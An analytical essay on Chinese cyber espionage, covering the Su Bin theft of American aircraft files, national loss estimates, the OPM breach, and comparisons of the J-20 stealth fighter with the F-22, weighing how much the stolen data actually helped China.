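The emails in the Su Bin case show in much more detail how thieves chose what to take. Su was a Chinese businessman with an office in Canada. His company, Lode-Tech, dealt in equipment for aircraft cable harnesses and had a handful of employees, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*. From 2008 to 2014 he worked with two hackers in China. Carr (2014), in *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC*, inferred from the original complaint that they were mercenaries who chose targets to suit their customers' research priorities. Prosecutors later identified the hackers as Chinese military officers.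 The two descriptions overlap because Su also wanted to sell the data for profit.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* describes how Su and the officers chose what to steal. In December 2009 Su sent one of the officers an email headed "Target", with the names and positions of American executives. After breaking into a network, the officer sent Su lists of the folders he could see. On 21 January 2010 he asked Su to write down which files on the C-17, Boeing's military transport aircraft, were important. Within days Su returned a list with the useful ones marked in yellow. The officer then stole what Su had marked, and Su translated some of it into Chinese.

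That list was 1,467 pages long, and Su highlighted 146 files or folders, at least 19 of which had "test" or "testing" in their names, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). Prosecutors argued in it that Su had been essential to the scheme because the officer would not have known what to steal without him. They had an interest in a longer sentence, but their evidence was good. Su had training in aviation, and he showed stolen C-17 files to experts in China, who had never seen such material before. In this case a specialist selected the files before they were stolen, which does not fit well with Lindsay's account of agencies overwhelmed by files that nobody can judge.

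How much the hackers took is less certain than most accounts suggest. The Register's *We found US MILITARY AIRCRAFT INTEL during raid on alleged Chinese hacker* (2014) reported that the thieves themselves claimed 630,000 files on the C-17, or 65 gigabytes. Air Force investigators now state "more than 630,000 files" as fact. But the sentencing papers cite another claim by the same hacker of 85,000 C-17 files, and the plea agreement gives no total. The FBI established that a long list of files in the emails matched the folders on Boeing's computers in detail. This confirms that the hackers had been inside those computers, but not which total is correct. According to Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014), there was no evidence that the C-17 data was classified.

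The hackers took much less on the two fighters. Investigators put the F-22 material at about 220 megabytes. It included images of a training presentation of more than 140 pages on the device that ejects missiles from the aircraft's internal weapons bay. The engineer who wrote the presentation swore that a reader could reverse-engineer much of the work from its drawings and descriptions. But the FBI had shown him only five images, so the court record does not establish that the hackers had the whole presentation.

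The F-35 document was a flight test plan that set out how many aircraft to build for testing, which components to test and how, and how long each phase should last. Lockheed engineers spent almost 60,000 working hours preparing the original, which they finished in August 2001. Su emailed a partly translated copy in May 2012. It contained pictures of a test aircraft that had not existed in 2001, so the thieves must have had a later version. The theft fits the idea that a capable thief mainly wants to save time on testing. A Chinese team could learn from the plan how an experienced company organises the work, but would still have to write a plan for its own aircraft and carry out the flight tests.

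In one of its own reports, the group famously boasted that the stolen data would let China catch up quickly with American levels and "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". The group had reasons to exaggerate, so the boast is closer to a request for support than to an engineer's assessment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*, the group addressed reports on the value of its work to the Second Department of the PLA's General Staff, which handled military intelligence. A 2011 report that Su edited, about a different military project, explained why the information was valuable and asked for support to collect more.

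What buyers would pay might be a better guide. Segal recounts in *After Chinese National Pleads Guilty* that Su complained that aviation companies were stingy, and Su told the court that he had made no money from the scheme. The firms may have thought the files were worth little, or they may have been unable to judge them before seeing them. A state-owned firm that expected to get the same data from the army for free also had little reason to pay Su. The low price is therefore only weak evidence against the boast.

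In *The Shadow War*, Sciutto (2019) claims more than the court papers support. He writes that the three men took tens of thousands of files on the fighters, and that China had "at least narrowed the gap" on all three aircraft. He quotes Bob Anderson, a former head of counter-intelligence at the FBI, who called the F-35 losses "a huge problem", but also reports that American military officers regarded the Chinese aircraft that followed as poor copies at best. These are opinions rather than measurements, and the aircraft have to be compared to establish what China gained.

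### Putting a price on it

The judge in Su's case needed a dollar figure for the loss, because American sentencing rules tie the length of a sentence to it. Colonel Amanda Myers, who ran the C-17 programme, calculated what it would cost to produce seven of the stolen manuals, at $200 for an hour of engineering work. Her figure was $1.9 million in 2016 dollars, or at least $1.5 million in 2010 dollars, just above a threshold in the rules. The defence's expert, who had not seen the manuals, put the cost at about $742,000.

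Myers's estimate is careful, but it covers only a few documents and cannot reliably be extended to the whole theft. At Myers's average of about $268,000 per manual, the 85,000 files would have cost $23 billion to produce, and the 630,000 files $169 billion. Nobody in court argued for these totals, which would be absurd because most of the files are not manuals. Most of the uncertainty comes from extrapolating from a few known documents to a total, and a national estimate has to do this for thousands of companies.

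The best-known estimates of national losses come from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private body led by Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China. In 2013 it put the annual loss at about $300 billion by comparing it with the value of American exports to Asia. In 2017 it gave a range of $225 billion to $600 billion a year, broken down as follows.

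| Part of the 2017 estimate | Low, $ billion | High, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | 29 | 41 |
| Pirated software | 18 | 18 |
| Stolen trade secrets | 180 | 540 |
| Total | 227 | 599 |

Trade secrets make up about four-fifths of the low total and nine-tenths of the high one. The commission calculated that part as 1 to 3 per cent of the American economy, a share it took from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the non-profit group CREATe.org. The study had inferred the share from measures such as research spending and the estimated size of tax evasion, fraud and the drug trade. Because the commission did not add up actual thefts, its figure would have been the same if China had stolen nothing that year. The $360 billion gap between the low and high figures for trade secrets comes from a guess, which may be right, that this kind of theft is about as big as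 other hidden wrongdoing.

The estimate also covers every country and every method, including employees who walk out with documents. People often leave out these limits when they repeat the number. Sciutto, citing the Office of the US Trade Representative, writes that losses are up to $600 billion a year and that China may be responsible for most of them. Rubrik's *To Catch a Thief Episode 5*, a blog post from a company that sells data security, puts the loss to Chinese hacking alone at $300 billion a year.

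Even a correct total would measure only what the victims lost, not what China gained, and Alexander's "transfer of wealth" has the same flaw. The price cut that Mandiant described may have been a true transfer, but the Boeing theft probably was not. American law barred Boeing from selling the C-17 to China, so Boeing would lose no sales there if China built a transport aircraft for its own air force. China could gain from the stolen files while Boeing lost little beyond the cost of the clean-up.

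The cost of producing a document is also a poor measure of what a country gains by stealing it. At $200 an hour, the F-35 test plan would have cost about $12 million to write. It might save a few weeks for a country that already knew how to run such tests, or years for one that didn't, if that country could understand the plan at all.

Researchers could compare the sales, research spending and patents of hacked firms over time with those of similar firms that were not hacked. This would be better than multiplying the size of the economy by a guessed percentage. However, hackers choose promising companies, which would have done better than their rivals anyway, and many victims never learn of the theft, so they would be wrongly counted as not hacked. To measure the thief's gain, researchers would also have to study the hacked firms' Chinese competitors.

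### The agreement of 2015

The promise that Xi and Obama made in September 2015 not to support commercial cyber theft looks like a chance to test whether the theft mattered. If the theft fell sharply afterwards, a slowdown in Chinese industry would suggest that it had mattered, and the lack of one would suggest that it had not.

It is hard to know whether theft fell. FireEye's count of intrusions dropped by more than five-sixths, but the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictment, the exposure of APT1 and Xi's reorganisation of the army could all have contributed. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it saw, so a shift from army units to the MSS, which was more skilful and harder to detect, would lower the count even if the hackers took just as much. Segal noted that the director of the NSA was still describing Chinese intrusions in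 2016. *Wired*, quoted in The China Project's *A Chinese spy and the Canadians arrested for spying in Dandong* (2018), judged that Beijing had cleaned up its act "for a while". By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the terms of the agreement.

Suppose the fall was real and lasted two years, and that hackers took 100 units of useful data in each of the previous ten years but 17 in each of these two. Over the twelve years they would have collected 1,034 units instead of 1,200, about 14 per cent less. Chinese engineers would still have had a decade of stolen files to work through. Turning a design into a product takes years, so any effect of the missing files would have appeared only after the hacking had picked up again.

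Chinese industry kept advancing after 2015, but this does not show whether theft mattered. Made in China 2025 and its subsidies began that year, and firms could replace hackers with insiders or hired engineers. Theft may never have mattered much, or it may have mattered but the pause in hacking was too short or not real. A slowdown would have been just as hard to interpret, because American tariffs and export controls tightened from 2018.

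A more precise test would compare industries where theft fell the most with those where it hardly changed, but FireEye still saw too few compromises in mid-2016 to break down by industry.

### Counts since the agreement

The American security firm CrowdStrike said in its 2025 threat report that activity by hackers linked to China rose 150 per cent in 2024. The Bureau's *Canada Opens to Chinese EVs* reports that, in a 2026 case over seized internet domains, the American government described a group that used a previously unknown flaw in a network appliance to enter three Energy Department national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and other targets. The choice of targets suggests that the hackers were still interested in research.

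Security firms sell protection against the intrusions they count, so they benefit commercially when the count rises. This need not make the counts false, but it affects what a firm chooses to count and which percentage it puts in the headline. A firm also sees more intrusions when it has more customers. Mandiant warned in 2013 that the growing number of APT1 victims might partly reflect its own growth. Government counts also depend on how many intrusions are detected. Anderson estimated that the FBI's cyber division knew of perhaps 10 per cent of such intrusions or fewer. If it knew of 10 per cent, a rise to 20 per cent would double the official count even if the number of intrusions stayed the same.

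Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Cohen's 224 incidents cover 23 years and all Chinese groups, while Mandiant found 115 American victims of APT1 alone in seven years. In a list of incidents, a campaign against dozens of companies may appear as a single entry, and a stolen mailbox may count the same as 6.5 terabytes of stolen company data.

Intrusion counts also include hackers who read diplomats' email or listen to telephone calls, not just those who copy a turbine design, so a year with more Chinese intrusions does not necessarily have more industrial espionage. Even when the purpose of an intrusion is clear, as with Boeing's C-17 files, public records show much of what the hackers took but not what it was worth to China.

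## Intelligence cases: the OPM breach and knowledge of an opponent's weapons

Some stolen files are useful without being turned into a product, unlike an engine drawing, which is useful only once someone has built a working engine from it. A negotiator who learns the other side's lowest price can use it at the next meeting, and a surveillance team that learns which diplomat is a spy can follow him that afternoon. Of Lindsay and Cheung's three stages, acquisition is no easier for such files, but absorption and application are routine work for an intelligence service.

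Much military information falls between these extremes.

| Stolen information | Work needed before it pays off | What ends its value |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's lowest price | Reading it before the meeting | The deal |
| Personnel records | Matching them with other records; surveillance | People retire or change jobs |
| Signals of an enemy radar | Programming warning receivers and jammers | The owner changes the signals |
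| How visible an aircraft is from each angle | Placing radars and training crews | The aircraft leaves service |
| Engine drawings | Alloys, machine tools, tests and a production line | The next generation of engines |

Model weights are closer to the top of this table than to the bottom.

### What the intruders took from OPM

The best-documented theft of information for direct use is the breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles hiring and personnel records for the US government. At the time, OPM also ran background checks for security clearances. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), the first known access was in July 2012, which investigators learned from malware they found in 2015. In March 2014 an outside party warned OPM of a breach. The intruder copied documents describing the systems that held the background checks while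 OPM was watching. On 7 May someone using a contractor's login set up another foothold. OPM missed it when it expelled the intruder it had been watching on 27 May.

From there the hackers took the background files in July and August 2014, the personnel records in December and the fingerprints around 26 March 2015. OPM raised the alarm on 15 April, after a contractor noticed traffic to a web domain registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name. The foothold gained in May 2014 had lasted 343 days, close to the 356-day average Mandiant found for APT1. Intruders had been in the network on and off since July 2012, almost three years.

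OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* reports that the stolen background-check files covered 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a check, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The stolen personnel records covered 4.2 million people, but 3.6 million of them were also in the background-check files, so the theft affected about 22.1 million people. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, up from the 1.1 million OPM (2015) first counted.

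The background files revealed much more than a staff list would. Depending on the post, applicants had to name relatives, close friends and foreign acquaintances, and report drug use and mental health treatment. Some files also contained notes from investigators' interviews.

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that OPM could have prevented the theft. The committee's Republican chairman had a political interest in criticising an agency of the Obama administration. But *Cyber Aware Case Study*, from ODNI, which oversees American intelligence, agrees that a second login check would have stopped the intruders from keeping their access. According to FedSmith (2016), the House report also said that the value of the files to a foreign intelligence service "cannot be overstated" and, more safely, that nobody would ever fully know it.

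### Evidence that China used the records

OPM's records were not industrial secrets, a distinction that James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, stressed. In testimony quoted in *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, a *Washington Post* report reprinted by HeraldNet, he called the breach "a form of theft or espionage" and acknowledged that the United States did the same kind of thing. The promise that Xi and Obama had just made covered only theft for commercial advantage, so it did not forbid another breach like the one at OPM.

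Senior officials soon gave different answers about whether anyone had used the data. *China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies* (Bennett and Hennigan, 2015) reported that William Evanina, the top American counter-intelligence official, answered "Absolutely" when asked whether adversaries had used hacked data against American operatives. Unnamed officials added that the MSS had combined the OPM files with medical data from the insurer Anthem and passenger records from United Airlines, and that at least one network of engineers and scientists who helped American agents abroad had been compromised. Ten days later Clapper told Congress he had seen no evidence that anyone had used the OPM data "in a nefarious way" (Nextgov, *Intelligence Chief*, 2015).

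The two statements may be compatible. Evanina was answering a question about several stolen databases and more than one country, while Clapper was talking about OPM alone. Clapper may also not have wanted to discuss a secret in public. But Evanina's "absolutely" is weaker evidence about China and OPM than it seems when quoted alone.

At the end of September 2015, current and former officials told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had pulled some officers out of the U.S. embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The OPM files included background checks on State Department employees but, the officials implied, not on the CIA officers who posed as their colleagues. China could therefore look for people on the embassy's staff list who were missing from the stolen files. The officials spoke anonymously, and the CIA declined to comment.

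If the report is right, it is the best public evidence that the theft changed a decision, although it was the United States that made the decision. The withdrawal left China with fewer American spies to watch, so China gained even if nobody in Beijing ever compared the two lists.

The most detailed account is *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, a 2020 Foreign Policy investigation by Zach Dorfman. It draws on three dozen or more interviews, far more material than reporters had in 2015. Three former officials told Dorfman that from around 2013 Chinese operatives were quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries, sometimes as soon as they had cleared passport control. The CIA suspected that China had identified them using stolen data, but it had no conclusive proof.

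The dates count against the idea that OPM's files exposed these officers. Hackers took the background files in the summer of 2014, so that theft cannot explain identifications that began a year earlier, or the approaches to officials' spouses that another source dated to 2012. Someone had been in the network since 2012, so an earlier theft that left no trace is possible. But Dorfman also reports simpler explanations. By about 2010, China was keeping databases of flights and passenger lists for its spies, and it had hacked biometric data from Bangkok's international airport. China evidently could find American officers without the OPM files, though the files could have made these methods more effective from 2014 onwards.

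The named and unnamed sources also talk about different things. Former officials who gave their names described fear and precautions. Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that American agencies changed how they screened applicants because China could now see what the screeners looked for. Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA official, said that the OPM breach only confirmed threats the agency already knew about. Claims about particular officers, including a suspicion that China passed OPM data to Russia, came from people who did not give their names. Intelligence officers can rarely speak on the record, so their anonymity doesn't make the claims false. But outsiders can't check them as easily, so they can be fairly confident about the American reaction and much less confident about what China did.

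### What the analysis required

Looking for spies by checking for missing records would also flag people who aren't spies, because records can be missing for innocent reasons. OPM says, for instance, that people whose last background check was before 2000 were less likely to be in the stolen files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embassy has 900 real diplomats and 100 intelligence officers, and that the stolen files are missing all of the officers and 10 per cent of the diplomats. Comparing the embassy's staff list with the files would then flag 190 people, 90 of them real diplomats.

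A second set of data makes the list much more accurate. If travel records show a suspicious pattern for 80 per cent of the officers and 10 per cent of the diplomats, 80 officers and 9 diplomats remain on the list. About nine in ten names are then correct, although the list misses 20 officers. The reports about Anthem and United matter because each database is a weak test by itself, and identifying officers depends on combining them.

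Doing this for millions of people takes computers, linguists and analysts who know what a spy's career looks like. A former senior NSA official told Dorfman that Chinese agencies learned to sift large stolen databases quickly around 2010 to 2012, and that they placed intelligence offices near language and data-processing centres. Using bulk personal data therefore also requires a kind of absorptive capacity. Unlike a wind tunnel, the staff and software can be reused on the next stolen database, whatever it contains.

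AI has probably reduced the work of reading the stolen files. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of the 21.5 million background files would need about 1,800 working years. Even in 2015, nobody had to read them all, because ordinary software could search names, dates and addresses. The interview notes were harder to search, but a language model can now go through them for debts, affairs or relatives in China with little human effort.

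Chinese intelligence has wanted such tools for some time. NewsNation's *‘No surprise’ Chinese spies using AI* summarises a *New York Times* report that MSS officers asked for a program that would instantly compile a dossier on any person of interest from number plates, phone data and contacts. Ruiz (2026), in *Machine Overmatch*, argues that such profiles need not be very accurate, since even a moderately good one saves time in finding a possible recruit. But she writes that merging data from different platforms is still difficult. In the embassy example, a program that confuses two people with the same name adds false suspects faster than a clerk would.

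The records lose value slowly. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA before the breach, said in the ODNI case study that the data would remain a treasure trove until the people in it "age off". Fingerprints last for life, so a border check could identify an officer travelling under a new name. OPM said in 2015 that the ability to misuse fingerprints was limited but could grow as technology changed.

Newer thefts can also bring old records up to date. In the campaign known as Salt Typhoon, Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies. Fortune (2024) reported that American officials believed the hackers wanted to find out who owned which phone and then listen to the government targets among them. The hackers could use what they heard immediately. Ruiz adds that they reportedly also got into the portals that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, which could show China which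 of its agents the Americans were watching.

In 2026 someone took personal data on about 3 million current and former service members and their families from the Pentagon's personnel centre. Whittaker (2026) notes in *What can we learn from the data breaches of FBI and Pentagon* that nobody yet knows who did it. In December, American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to get into several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Artex automates the break-in, so AI may now be making such records easier to steal as well as to read.

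All this helps China's spies more than its engineers. One possible link to technology is that the background files covered contractors, so a recruiter could use them to find an aerospace engineer with debts. The published accounts of the breach describe attempts to recruit translators, but none to recruit such an engineer.

### Knowing a weapon well enough to defeat it

A state can also use stolen data about a weapon to defend against it. The theft of F-35 data raised this possibility in 2009, and the physics of radar makes it plausible.

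A stealth aircraft reflects very little radar energy back towards the transmitter, but the amount depends on the angle and the wavelength. The distance at which a given radar can detect an object grows with the fourth root of the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how much it reflects. If an aircraft reflects 100 times as much from the side as from the front, a radar that detects it at 30 kilometres head-on will detect it at about 95 kilometres side-on. A defender with a stolen table of its radar cross-sections at different angles and wavelengths would know where to place existing radars to cover the routes that attacking pilots had considered safest.

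Chinese pilots could use the number of modules in the aircraft's own radar, which the NSA believed China had learned, to judge more exactly how close they could come. If the power of each module stays the same, a radar's range grows with the three-quarter power of the number of modules, so an estimate that is 20 per cent too high makes the range look about 15 per cent too long. The radar's signals would be more useful to know, because a jammer has to imitate them or drown them out. Test results can show how tightly a missile turns or the conditions in which its seeker fails, and a pilot can use that without new equipment.

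A change of tactics may take weeks of training, but a new jammer takes longer because it has the usual problems of design and manufacture. Once the Americans know that a thief has a radar's signals, they can also reprogram the radar, although they cannot easily change the shape of an aircraft. Countermeasures therefore lose much of their value if the victim discovers the theft, which gives the thief a reason to hide them until a war.

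This secrecy is one reason there is so little public evidence of use. The clearest report of a relevant theft dates from June 2018, when the *Washington Post* reported that MSS hackers had taken 614 gigabytes from a US Navy contractor, including sensor data and a submarine unit's electronic warfare library. Such a library normally contains the signals a crew uses to recognise foreign radars, so China may have learned which of its own radars the Americans could identify. The newspaper's sources, unnamed officials, described what China took but not what it did next. The long-wavelength radars that China sells and advertises as able to find stealth aircraft are poor evidence of theft, because textbooks explain why long wavelengths help.

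An American case shows what better evidence would look like. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar institute, photographed secret documents for the CIA from 1979 until his arrest in 1985. According to the agency's published history of the case, his early material led the US Air Force to reverse its plans for a $70 million fighter electronics package. The theft, the decision it changed and the rough amount of money involved are known because the country that gained from the theft later published an account of it.

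China has published nothing of the kind about American weapons. If it has moved its radars or retrained its pilots because of stolen files, the advantage in a war could be large, but the usual measures of a technology gap would not show it.

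## Weapons compared: Chinese and American military aircraft

If Chinese engineers made good use of the files that hackers took from American contractors, the effects should be visible in Chinese weapons. One way to check is to compare American weapons whose data the hackers copied with their nearest Chinese counterparts, looking at when they entered service, how they perform and what they cost. Court papers or leaked NSA documents indicate that hackers got at least some of the data on three American aircraft. The nearest Chinese counterpart to the F-22 fighter is the J-20, to the F-35 the J-35, and to the C-17 transport the Y-20.

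Such a comparison cannot show how the J-20 would have turned out without espionage, so Gilli and Gilli also compare it with a much older case in which the copier had far less access to the original.

### A battleship and a stealth fighter

In 1906 Britain commissioned Dreadnought, a battleship with the firepower of two or three earlier battleships. Germany seemed badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of experience in building modern ones. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, was worried about cost. His officials received reports of the new type of ship from 1903 but ignored them, and he held back German research on turbines.

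Germany nevertheless matched the Dreadnought in three to five years. By 1910–11 German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some better than the British ones. Six inches of armour plate from the German steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of a British make. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45 per cent of their shells and the Germans with 2.3 per cent.

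China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s, when its experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It had much more foreign material to work with than Germany. According to the Gillis, Chinese hackers broke into the Pentagon's systems in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it had help from Russia and Israel. Yet the J-20 was only commissioned in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. Each aircraft took about twenty years to develop.

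In 2019, the Gillis judged the J-20 inferior in shape, engines and software. Its sides and rear reflected too much radar energy, and its canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones, made it easier to detect from the front. Its engines could not supercruise (sustain supersonic flight without afterburners) or swivel their exhaust to help the aircraft turn. Chinese media reported trouble with its flight-control software. The Gillis had little information about its radar or the software that combines data from its sensors. They inferred, reasonably at the time, that these must be poor too because they are harder to make than flight controls.

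The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* suggests that China may have chosen a less stealthy shape, with canards, because it lacked the software to keep a stealthier one in the air. If so, even a perfect drawing of the F-22's outline would have been of little use to China without the flight software, which nobody had stolen.

Robert Farley, an American professor who writes on military affairs, objected to the choice of cases. He argued in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* that the Dreadnought mostly recombined existing technology, whereas stealth came from research at the frontier. Japan and the United States had the idea for such a ship before Britain but built more slowly. Farley thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern parallel, and China seemed to have mastered those more easily than stealth.

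Germany and China also differed in industrial strength, which has little to do with the complexity of the weapons they copied. Germany was already a first-rank industrial power, while China in the late 1990s was not. German shipyards were new to battleships, but a German steelmaker produced better armour than Britain's. This difference in industrial strength must explain some of the gap between five years and twenty, but two cases are too few to show how much.

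### Time and cost

The dates limit which thefts could have influenced the J-20's shape. The aircraft was on the runway at Chengdu, where China builds it, in late 2010. Engineers settle a fighter's basic shape years before it reaches the runway, so any stolen files that affected the J-20's shape must have arrived by about 2008. Data taken in 2011 came too late, as did the F-35 test plan that Su Bin sent in May 2012. Later files could still have helped with testing, coatings, software and production.

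The J-20's resemblance to the F-22 is weak evidence of theft because much of the physics was public. In 1962, a Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections, and American engineering professors have written about stealth since the 1980s.

Stolen test plans should save time between the first flight and entry into service. The first F-22 flew in 1997, and the type entered service eight years later. The J-20 first flew in January 2011 and entered service in late 2016 or 2017, depending on the source, so this stage took about two years less. That is roughly consistent with the stolen plans being useful. But China put the J-20 into service with a stopgap engine, and anonymous Chinese sources said it had rushed because of tension in the South China Sea. The stage may therefore have been shorter because China was willing to accept an unfinished aircraft.

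Old forecasts offer another rough way to estimate when China would have built its aircraft without theft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, US defense secretary Robert Gates cited intelligence in April 2009 that Russia would have a fifth-generation fighter, one of the F-22's class, in operation in 2016 and China in 2020. China's J-20 came three or four years earlier than forecast. If the forecasters ignored theft but were otherwise right, theft would account for those three or four years. But Russia's fighter, the Su-57, was about four years late, with the first production aircraft delivered only at the end of 2020. Errors of four years were evidently normal for such forecasts, so forecasting error alone could explain the J-20's early arrival.

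The Gillis miscalculate how much less a J-20 costs than an F-22. They quote an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and conclude that China saved 14 to 20 per cent. The difference is $23 million to $43 million, or about 16 to 30 per cent of the American price. A saving of up to 30 per cent is harder to dismiss as unimpressive, although China got a worse aircraft.

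Neither percentage measures the effect of theft well. Stolen designs should mainly reduce development costs, and nobody outside China knows what the J-20 cost to develop. The price of each aircraft depends more on wages and on how many the factory has built. By a common rule of thumb in aerospace, the cost per aircraft falls by about 15 per cent each time the total number built doubles, so the 500th J-20 would cost about 42 per cent less than the 50th. Production experience alone could therefore lower the cost by more than the whole difference the Gillis were trying to explain.

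### The record since 2019

China had built fewer than 50 J-20s when the Gillis' article appeared. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) collects outside observers' estimates since then.

| Date | J-20s | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | about 50 | Aircraft built, probably including pre-production ones |
| Late 2022 | at least 200 | Aircraft received by the air force, judging by construction numbers |
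| Early 2023 | at least 150 | Aircraft in the front-line fleet |
| Mid-2024 | about 195 | Aircraft in service, judging partly by satellite images |
| Autumn 2025 | 300 | Airframes built, judging by one aircraft's serial number |
| Mid-2026 | about 500 | Aircraft delivered, according to the observer Andreas Rupprecht |

The estimates do not fit together well. The figure for late 2022 is higher than the one for mid-2024, partly because they count different things. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a January 2026 paper from a British defence think tank, puts production at about 120 a year in late 2025, up from about 20 in 2020. At that rate, 300 aircraft in autumn 2025 would have grown to about 400 by the following summer. Either the factory builds aircraft faster than RUSI thought, or the 300th aircraft was built well before someone photographed it, or the estimate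 of 500 is too high.

Even 400 would be more than twice the United States' 185 F-22s, of which 143 are assigned to combat units. But the United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011 and has bought F-35s since, so the F-22 fleet was easy to overtake.

RUSI called the J-20s of 2020 relatively immature and the current J-20A mature. All the fighters China still produces now have modern electronically scanned radars. Two long-range air-to-air missiles in Chinese service, the PL-15 and PL-17, outrange their American and European equivalents. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots flying the Chinese J-10CE shot down at least one French-built Indian air force Rafale with the export version of the PL-15. The Pakistanis claimed a range of 200 kilometres.

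The missiles are evidence against crediting China's progress to theft, because a country cannot get ahead of the leader just by copying. Hackers may have taken plans for a missile that the United States had not yet fielded, but RUSI's paper contains no evidence of this. The missiles fit Farley's view that guided weapons are easier to master than stealth.

The J-35 and the F-35 are a second pair of stealth fighters to compare. The J-35 is smaller than the J-20 and has land and carrier versions, and China was probably still making it at a low rate in late 2025. The F-35 entered service in 2015, so the lag is about ten years, compared with eleven or twelve for the J-20 and F-22. Hackers took far more data on the F-35 than court papers confirm for the F-22, so if theft helped China catch up, the lag should be shorter for the J-35. But one or two years is a small difference, and RUSI expects the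 J-35 to use experience and technology from the J-20, which would shorten the lag anyway. The J-35 also has two engines where the F-35 has one, so much of its internal structure has to be different. Chinese state media describe the J-35 as "independently developed", according to Sun (2026), in *China's J-35A stealth fighter arrives in Zhuhai for first-ever static display*.

In December 2024 China began flying two tailless aircraft, which Western analysts call the J-36 and the J-50. No air force has a tailless fighter in service for China to copy. Both aircraft are still prototypes, and FlightGlobal reports that the Pentagon thinks they could be operational by 2035. If they take as long as the J-20 did to go from first flight to service, they would enter service in about 2031.

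This evidence counts against the Gillis' forecasts. They wrote that there was "little reason to believe" China had done better with the J-20's avionics than with its shape and engines, and quoted experts who thought China was unlikely to narrow the engine gap soon. They doubted the reliability of the stopgap Chinese engine because three of the four J-20s at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018 had flown with Russian ones. A year later, the factory switched to a Chinese engine, the WS-10C, according to The Diplomat's *China's J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023).

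Their theory that a copier can no longer catch up for a fraction of the leader's time and money has held up better than their forecasts. China has spent a great deal of time and money. But the theory is hard to refute because it can explain slow progress by the difficulty of copying and fast progress by China having spent as much as the leader. Only figures for what China spent on development could refute it, and China doesn't publish them.

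### What is still worse or unknown

Outsiders do not know how visible the J-20 is to radar. It still has canards, and China closely guards the performance of its coatings. The Gillis argued in their reply to Farley that being second in stealth may count for little, because tiny defects can give an aircraft away. Radar range grows with the fourth root of the amount an aircraft reflects, so a defect that doubles the reflection extends the range by only about 19 per cent. But a good stealth aircraft reflects so little that one badly fitted panel might multiply the total by ten, which would extend the range by almost 80 per cent. The Gillis are right that details matter, but an aircraft that a radar detects at 50 kilometres instead of 28 is still much harder to fight than one it detects at 200.

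The J-20 has no known combat record, and American officers' opinions of it depend on what they are arguing for. General Kenneth Wilsbach, who led the US air forces in the Pacific, said in 2022 that it was not "anything to lose a lot of sleep over". Early in 2025 Brigadier General Doug Wickert, warning that the US Air Force was smaller and older than ever, predicted that by 2027 China would have five fifth-generation fighters for every three American ones west of the international date line. Wickert was also comparing fleet sizes, whereas Wilsbach was judging the aircraft itself.

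Chinese pilots still have less operational experience than American ones, but RUSI reports that Chinese training has become much more realistic. One reason is that China has hired significant numbers of former Western military pilots as teachers, which gave it tacit knowledge of how to fight in the air.

### Engines

Engines have been the slowest part of the J-20 to develop. In a modern fighter engine, the gas that drives the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal blades. Special alloys, coatings and fine internal cooling channels let the blades survive. Makers learn which casting and coating methods work largely by trial and error, so a schematic can show where the channels go but not how to cast thousands of blades without flaws.

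China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, according to Gilli and Gilli. It also had Russian engines to take apart and, if the NSA documents are accurate, detailed schematics of the F-35's engine. Even so, one of its new engines exploded in a ground test during those years.

China always intended the J-20 to use the WS-15 engine, which engineers began developing in the 1990s. TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* gives the reported thrust of each engine involved.

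| Engine | Aircraft | Maximum thrust, pounds |
|---|---|---|
| WS-10, most powerful versions | J-20 | 32,000–35,000 |
| F119 | F-22 | about 35,000 |
| WS-15 | J-20A | at least 36,000, with a goal of 40,000 |

The gap in maximum thrust was small even before the WS-15. But these figures are for flight with afterburners, which burn fuel very quickly. Supercruise depends on an engine's thrust without afterburners, and the F-22 has been able to supercruise since 2005. A Pentagon report quoted by Janes still listed supercruise and swivelling nozzles among the upgrades China was preparing for the J-20. The WS-15 did not have swivelling nozzles in the photographs available in 2024.

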